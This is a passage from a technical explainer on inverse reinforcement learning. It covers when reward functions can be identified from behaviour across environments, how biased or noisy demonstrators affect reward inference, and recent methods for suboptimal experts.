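| i = 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| i = 2 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| i = 3 | −0.43 | −0.14 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| i = 4 | −0.56 | −0.33 | −0.11 | 0.11 |

Each column has a different pattern of signs, so a robot must know θ exactly to act optimally in every version. This takes log|Θ| bits, and the original behaviour reveals none of them. The objection about scale does not apply, because the penalty is −1 for every θ.

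The requirement is strict only because the robot must be exactly optimal. If θ is 3 and the robot believes it is 4, the robot acts suboptimally only in version 4, where it loses 0.11 per step. A rough estimate of θ would be enough for many purposes, but a robot that has seen only the original behaviour does not have even that.

### Watching the same person in several environments

An observer can also use the new dynamics to learn θ. Watching an informed, rational person act in version i shows whether θ is at least i. If the observer can choose the version, they can start in the middle and halve the range of possible values each time, which identifies one of 64 parameters in six environments.

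Amin and Singh extend this idea to any reward that depends only on the state, for an observer who can design the dynamics freely. The observer first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay or move to the other state in its pair. The agent's choices show which state in each pair is better, and repeated rounds identify the best state and, in the same way, the worst. In every other state, the observer then offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads permanently to either the best or the worst state. By adjusting the odds through binary search, the observer finds where each state's reward lies between the two extremes. The number of environments grows with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough. The observer recovers the reward up to scale and an added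 constant, which is all that a strictly optimal agent can reveal.

A similar gamble would distinguish between the caterer's two remaining tastes. Suppose the kitchen offers only plain food or a surprise box, which contains spicy food 30 per cent of the time and mild food otherwise. Under θ1 the box is worth 3 and plain food 4, so an informed caterer serves plain food. Under θ3 the box is worth 6, so the caterer serves it.

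Few observers can design dynamics so freely. Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only move the walls of a maze. If an animal always takes the shortest path to a square x, the experimenter can't tell whether it also values a square y on the way. Other mazes can settle this, for example by showing that the animal prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. In simulated mazes with 100 squares and rewards of up to 10, the best result from any single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square. Amin and Singh choose each new maze with a greedy algorithm that tries to eliminate as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible.

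For the entropy-regularised planner, two environments can be enough. Cao and colleagues write the reward formula once for each environment, with value functions v₁ and v₂. The reward is the same in both, so setting the two expressions equal removes it and leaves one linear equation for each state-action pair:

v₁(s) − γ₁ · Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) · v₁(s′) − v₂(s) + γ₂ · Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) · v₂(s′) = λ · log(π₂(a | s)/π₁(a | s)).

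The observer knows the right-hand side and has to solve for 2|S| unknown values. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) prove that the reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the system's matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, meaning the system has that many independent equations. They generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time.

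The environments can have the same dynamics if their discount factors differ. A patient person and an impatient one with the same tastes weigh the future differently, so comparing their choices helps to separate immediate rewards from later ones. This works only if the actions lead to sufficiently different next states. If actions had no influence on the next state, people would only ever choose between actions within the same state. In a grid of 100 squares, Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward either by changing how often moves went astray or by changing only the discount factor.

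Some parts of a reward cannot be inferred from behavior in any environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify the reward if the state includes a variable that evolves on its own, such as the weather. For example, a person's choices cannot reveal how much they like sunny days, because no action changes the weather.

Not knowing the true reward is often harmless. Rolland and colleagues give a test for whether every reward that fits the observed experts would also produce an optimal policy in a given new environment. In a grid with random wind, the reward was never fully identifiable, but observing four experts under different wind patterns was enough to plan for any other pattern. In a model of business investment with 400 states, the rank was 552, below the 799 required to identify the reward, but the observer could still predict behaviour under much more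 volatile productivity. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of three known features made it exactly identifiable.

### What these methods require

Results that need only two environments to identify the reward depend on the planner's randomness. An optimal planner with a deterministic policy reveals at most |S| log|A| bits per environment, so no finite number of environments can determine a reward exactly if it can be any real number. An entropy-regularised planner's action probabilities contain much more information, but such a planner is irrational by Chan and colleagues' definition, because it sometimes takes actions that yield less reward.

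The observer must also know λ. Otherwise, the scale of the reward is again ambiguous, as it is when the observer does not know a designer's β. In practice, the observer has to estimate the action probabilities from long records of behaviour, and often the transition probabilities too. Small errors in the estimated transitions can make the rank condition appear to hold when it does not, so Rolland and colleagues give a stricter test for this case.

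A wrong discount factor can be harder to notice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tested this with two experts in a toy environment. For every pair of discount factors the researchers assumed, exactly one reward, up to a constant, reproduced both experts' behaviour. About 40 per cent of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks, so a unique and perfect fit did not show that the observer had found the true reward.

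The reward must also be the same function of state and action in every environment. If the reward depends on the next state, as in the URMDP of Chan and colleagues, an observer can add a shaping term that changes no optimal policy under any dynamics, as long as the discount factor stays the same. New dynamics then cannot remove the ambiguity, but it does not affect planning with that discount factor.

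Demonstrations are often hard to collect, so it matters which environments the observer chooses. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) presents a method that first cycles through all the available environments, because early estimates are too poor to show which are informative. It then repeatedly picks the environment whose optimal policy is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After n rounds, the largest loss in any available environment shrinks roughly as 1/n, however many environments there are. This guarantee assumes an entropy-regularised expert with a known λ and a reward that is linear in known features. If the assumed λ is wrong, an additional error remains. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than its competitors to learn an equally transferable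 reward.

All these methods also assume that the expert knows θ. Suppose an observer wrongly believes that the uninformed caterer knows θ. The caterer serves spicy food from the original menu, which appears to rule out θ2. When the kitchen offers only plain food or the surprise box, the box's mean reward is (3 + 4.2 + 6)/3 = 4.4, so the caterer prefers it to plain food. The observer concludes that the guest has taste θ3, although all three tastes are still equally likely. Adding environments would only give the observer a more accurate estimate of the caterer's mean reward.

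## Whether imperfect behaviour reveals more

Chan and colleagues claim that a biased or noisy planner can reveal more about the reward than a rational one, as long as the observer models its faults correctly. For example, a caterer who serves the guest's favourite dish every day never shows how much better it is than the others. A caterer who occasionally serves something else may show this, if worse mistakes are rarer than minor ones. Chan and colleagues designed the planner with the numbered list of policies purely to be informative, so the claim's practical importance depends on whether ordinary human mistakes have a similar effect.

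### Biases as changes to the Bellman update

Psychologists have described many biases, some only in words. Chan and colleagues simulate a range of them by altering one part of the Bellman equation at a time.

| Bias | What changes |
|---|---|
| Noise (Boltzmann) | An average replaces the maximum over actions, with weights proportional to e^(β × value of the action) |
| Illusion of control | The planner raises each transition probability to the power n and rescales |
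| Optimism or pessimism | The planner multiplies each transition probability by e^(ω × value of the outcome) and rescales |
| Loss aversion (prospect) | A gain of x counts as log(1 + x), and a loss of x as −c · log(1 + x) |
| Peak reward (extremal) | The planner cares about the best moment on a path instead of the sum |
| Strong discounting | γ is smaller than it should be |
| Short horizon | The planner looks only h steps ahead |
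| Hyperbolic discounting | (r + v)/(1 + kv) replaces r + γv |

A positive ω makes the planner optimistic. With ω = 3.16, it treats an even chance between outcomes worth 1 and 0 as a 96 per cent chance of the better one. The Boltzmann-rational planner picks actions at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights in the table. The other planners take whichever action they rate highest.

### What noise reveals

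For noise, Chan and colleagues prove their claim with one state and two actions. Action a₁ earns θ, a whole number from 1 to |Θ|, and a₂ earns 0. All values of θ are equally likely. A rational planner always takes a₁, so its policy reveals nothing. For the Boltzmann-rational planner, the future is worth the same after either action and cancels out, which leaves

π(a₁) = 1/(1 + e^(−βθ)).

If β is positive, this probability rises with θ, so no two parameters share a policy. An observer who knows β and the exact probabilities can recover the parameter:

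θ = (1/β) · ln(π(a₁)/π(a₂)).

The noisy planner's policy leaves no uncertainty about the reward, so it reveals log|Θ| bits, which can be arbitrarily large. A deterministic planner with one state and two actions can reveal at most 1 bit. The noisy planner can reveal more because a probability has infinitely many possible values.

The same argument applies to the two-state example in which a robot must know θ exactly to act well under every version of the dynamics. There, a Boltzmann-rational person takes a₁ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(θ + 1))), and this probability identifies θ.

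In both examples, the observer must know β to fix the scale of the reward. More actions can remove this difficulty, as the caterer with three possible tastes shows. With β = 0.2, the caterer serves the dishes with these probabilities:

| Dish | θ1 | θ2 | θ3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spicy | 69.6% | 15.3% | 94.4% |
| Mild | 9.4% | 50.7% | 1.7% |
| Plain | 21.0% | 34.0% | 3.8% |

Serving the wrong dish reduces the reward by at least 6 under θ1 and at least 16 under θ3, so the caterer makes this mistake less often under θ3. The noisy caterer's full policy reveals all 1.585 bits, compared with 0.918 for the rational caterer.

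The observer can tell θ1 from θ3 without knowing β. The logarithm of the ratio of spicy to plain meals is β times the difference in their rewards, which is 6β under θ1 and 16β under θ3. For plain and mild meals, the logarithm is 4β under both. The first logarithm is therefore 1.5 times the second under θ1 and four times the second under θ3, whatever β is. The frequencies thus reveal the relative strength of the guest's preferences, which no amount of optimal behaviour on this menu would show.

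Random choice need not be a mistake. A planner may randomise on purpose to guard against uncertain rewards. Rawat and Rust describe another explanation, common in economics, in which decision-makers always choose optimally but respond to things the observer can't see. Suppose the quality of the ingredients varies each day and only the caterer knows it. Serving plain food when the spices are stale is a good choice, but it looks random to an outsider. If these hidden variations follow the bell-like extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities have the same exponential form as the Boltzmann planner's. The information then comes from variation in the circumstances rather than from irrationality.

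### From exact policies to observed choices

An observer usually sees the planner's choices rather than their probabilities, and the gain can then disappear. With β = 1, the planner in the proof takes a₁ with probability 0.9991 if θ is 7 and 0.9997 if θ is 8. The chance of 1,000 choices without a mistake is 40 per cent if θ is 7 and 72 per cent if θ is 8, so seeing no mistakes favours θ = 8 by less than two to one. If θ were 50 or 51, no realistic record would contain a mistake, and the noisy planner's choices would be as uninformative as the rational planner's. Too much noise also makes the choices uninformative, because when β is close to zero the planner picks each action about equally often whatever θ is.

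One meal from the noisy caterer reveals 0.39 bits on average, compared with 0.918 bits for the rational caterer. It takes at least three noisy meals to match one rational meal. After that, only the noisy caterer's record can keep adding information. The noise also leaves the guests worse off by an average of 1.6 a day.

### The simulations

Chan and colleagues tested their claim on simulated people. An experimenter can't assign a bias to a real person, and can't check an inferred reward without knowing the true one. Asking people about their rewards doesn't solve the problem, because interpreting the answers requires assumptions about the same biases.

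The first test used 20 random MDPs with 64 parameters each. The observer saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour, knew the type and strength of the bias, and applied Bayes' rule exactly. Every bias except the prospect type, at its best setting, led to a lower log loss than rational planning, and the advantage grew with more data. After 30 steps, the most informative planner was the optimist with ω = 3.16, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1 and noise with β = 10. Despite its name, the illusion of control with n = 0.1 makes the planner underestimate its control, because an 80 per cent chance of success looks like 53 per cent.

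Many other settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones. Chan and colleagues also chose the best setting of each bias using the same simulations they used to compare it with rational planning. The results therefore show that most of these biases are informative at some strength, but not that people's actual biases are informative.

The second test, on a 5×5 grid, makes the mechanism easier to see. A person crosses slippery ice to reach one of two rewards, each worth between 0 and 4, and loses 10 by falling into a hole. A fifth of moves go sideways. Whether the rewards are worth 4 and 1 or 4 and 0, a rational person takes a detour around the hole to the larger one. Someone who looks only five steps ahead goes to the smaller reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so this person's route distinguishes the two cases. Optimism can also help, because in some squares a rational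 person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, whereas an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. Both biases make the person's choices depend on differences in θ that don't affect a rational person's choices, and neither involves randomness. The overall results closely resembled those for the random MDPs.

In the driving simulation with four possible weights on speed, Chan and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the driver planned. They also ran a second inference method, which returns a single best estimate of the weights.

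| Planning horizon | Information gain (nats) | Similarity of estimated and true weights | Score when driving by the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

A similarity of 1 means the estimated weights are proportional to the true ones, and a score of 1 means optimal driving. With a horizon of 3 or 5, drivers who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake the front one of two slower cars, while the others merged between the two. With a horizon of 7, every driver merged between them.

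The observer learned little more than whether the weight on speed was high. The gains at horizons 3 and 5 almost exactly match the 0.693 nats from dividing four equally likely weights into two pairs and the 0.562 nats from separating one weight from the other three. The table also shows that the most informative driver did not lead to the best driving. Chan and colleagues started the second method's search from the true weights, an advantage that no real observer would have.

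### When the observer has the wrong model

All these gains depend on a correct model of the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat every biased person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, this mistake harmed inference far more than any difference between the biases had, and the result could be worse than keeping the prior. On the grid, a person who looks at most four steps ahead may go to a small reward because a larger one is too far away to see. An observer who assumes only noise concludes that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one.

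Observers with an approximate model of the bias often inferred the reward much better than those who assumed noise. In many cases, they only needed to know the type of bias, not its strength. Even an observer who mistook a short horizon for strong discounting, or the reverse, did better than one who assumed noise.

Knowing the type is not always enough. Suppose the guest has taste θ1 and the caterer's β is 0.2, but the observer believes it is 0.1. A caterer that careless would serve spicy food 52 per cent of the time under θ1 and 75 per cent under θ3. The actual caterer serves it about 70 per cent of the time, so the observer favours θ3. After 100 days with the dishes in their expected proportions, the observer considers θ3 about 270 times as likely as θ1. A rational caterer would mislead an observer who assumes β = 0.2 even faster, since ten spicy meals in a row favour θ3 over θ1 by 21 to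 1.

This error does no harm on the original menu, because spicy food is best under both tastes. *Supervised Reward Inference* cites a related general result by Skalse and Abate that, given enough data, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality finds the right optimal policies only if the person takes optimal actions most often. The error can do harm when the menu changes. If the kitchen offers only plain food or the surprise box, the observer who believes the guest's taste is θ3 chooses the box, although this guest would be better off with plain food.

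*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives two results on how quickly error in the inferred reward grows with error in the observer's model of a person. The first is that, if actions are continuous, the person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the model in every state and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof constructs a person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely in practice.

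Their second result rules out such cases by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability is concave in θ and sufficiently curved. Roughly, once an action becomes less likely as θ rises, it cannot become more likely again. The expected squared error in θ is then at most 2/c times the average divergence between the model and the person's behaviour, where c measures the curvature. The bound is weak if the person rarely makes mistakes. For the two-action Boltzmann planner with β = 1 and θ up to 8, c is about 0.0003, so the bound multiplies the divergence by almost 6,000.

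Hong and colleagues also tested real behaviour by having ten people play Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from their play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer's error shrank steadily as the researchers moved its model of the players from near-optimal play towards a program trained to imitate them. This supports work on better models of people, although the unknown reward was a single number and the analysis assumed that the data could identify it.

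### Learning the bias together with the reward

Chan and colleagues suggest that learning how people are irrational is probably easier than making them act rationally. But an observer who must infer both the bias and the reward can't do so from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any reward is compatible with any behaviour under some planner. For example, a caterer who serves spicy food every day may be pleasing a guest who loves it, trying to displease one who hates it, or serving it out of habit to one who doesn't care.

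Watching the caterer choose from new menus wouldn't show which of the three explanations is right, because all three can fit whatever the caterer does next. This ambiguity is therefore worse than the one Amin and Singh remove by changing the environment. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing the signs of both barely changes that length, and an explanation from pure habit can be shorter than the true one. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which observation alone cannot supply. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

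Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried two assumptions of this sort. Both versions of their method assume the person plans the same way across similar tasks. The first also uses tasks with known rewards to learn how the person plans, and the second starts from an optimal planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour. The researchers simulated 12 kinds of planner on grids of 196 squares and measured how much of the best possible reward an agent earned by following the inferred reward.

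| How the observer models the planner | Average share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Learns it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Starts from an optimal planner and adjusts it | 86.4% |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Assumes optimality | 67.0% |
| Learns it with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The last row fits Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Learning the planner worked better than either fixed assumption, but the planner had to be approximated with a neural network, and the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning. When the demonstrator was optimal, both learning methods earned about 87 per cent, while an observer with an exact planning algorithm earned 98.1 per cent.

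The individual results are also relevant to Chan and colleagues' claim, because some imperfect planners were more useful to watch than an optimal one and others were less useful. With known rewards for training, the observer earned 86.9 per cent after watching an optimal planner, and 98.5 and 98.8 per cent after watching two noisy planners that discounted hyperbolically. After watching a noisy, overconfident planner, it earned only 79.2 per cent.

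### Demonstrations that are meant to teach

A person who wants to inform the observer can lose less reward by using a code than by making random mistakes. Suppose the caterer serves plain food on the first day under θ1, mild food under θ2 and spicy food under θ3, and the observer knows this code. One meal then reveals all 1.585 bits of information about θ. The caterer loses 6 units of reward under θ1 and none under θ2 or θ3, for an average total loss of 2, whereas the noisy caterer loses 1.6 every day.

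*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that designers should expect people who know a robot is learning from them to depart from expert behaviour in this way. In *Showing versus Doing*, first presented in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) found that people do. In their model, the probability that a teacher picks a path depends on how strongly that path would convince an observer of the true reward.

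In one experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or carried a penalty. Some people just did the task, while others knew that a partner would learn from watching them. The second group walked over more kinds of safe tile and revisited squares more often, 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10. A standard inference algorithm recovered the rewards better from their paths, though it did not account for teaching. The two groups still earned about the same total reward, because extra steps over safe tiles carried no penalty. Informative behaviour can therefore be optimal when several paths are optimal and the person picks the one that reveals most.

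An observer may not know whether someone is teaching. If the observer expects the caterer's code but the caterer is serving the guest's favourite dish, spicy food under θ1 makes the observer wrongly certain of θ3. An observer who takes the meal at face value stays undecided between θ1 and θ3. The opposite mistake is milder. If the caterer uses the code under θ1 and the observer assumes ordinary noise with β = 0.2, plain food raises the probability of θ1 slightly, from 33 to 36 per cent, although θ2 now looks more likely than θ1. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that literal interpretation is more robust in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff, and experiments with human data support this.

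Teaching also takes effort. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that people may find it easier to perform a task nearly optimally than to work out what a robot would learn from each action. Near-optimal behaviour is also plentiful. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommendations by 16 to 24 per cent. Nobody had to teach the system, or to act short-sightedly for its benefit, which Chan and colleagues suggest people might learn to do.

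### Recent methods for imperfect demonstrators

Some recent work uses more flexible models of the person. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) replaces the single β with a separate value for each feature of the reward. The robot asks for new demonstrations that focus on features the first ones left unclear, then assumes a high β for those features and a low one for the rest. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers rewards from people whose policy changes because they are still learning, without requiring them to be noisily optimal. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers the person's biases.

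*Supervised Reward Inference* trains a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, so that the network can map new behaviour directly to a reward without a model of the person. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the method came close to the maximum for every type of planner. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations were only gestures towards the goal. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for a robot trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress.

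The same experiments support the mechanism behind Chan and colleagues' claim. Demonstrations aimed at a systematically wrong place, such as the mirror image of the goal, were more useful than very noisy ones because each goal still produced distinct behaviour. But the training data came from 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each, performance on the pick-and-place task fell almost to zero. New demonstrations must also come from the same kind of demonstrator as the training examples.

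A third approach needs only a limit on how much value each demonstrator loses, not a detailed model or known rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) adds such demonstrators to an optimal one, while Kim and colleagues do not need an optimal one. They tested their method on a grid with 20 shortcut portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. With one demonstrator, the truly optimal policy scored 0.389 below the best possible value under the inferred reward. With 20 demonstrators, the gap fell to 0.043. For a standard method that assumes noisy rationality, the gap fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method treated the demonstrators' shared ignorance as a preference.

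Kim and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained a language model on arithmetic problems, with five demonstrators who could each use only one of five calculation tools. The learned reward ranked a correct solution above a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for the standard method. Their guarantees assume the stated limits are true. If the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking the results on separate data.
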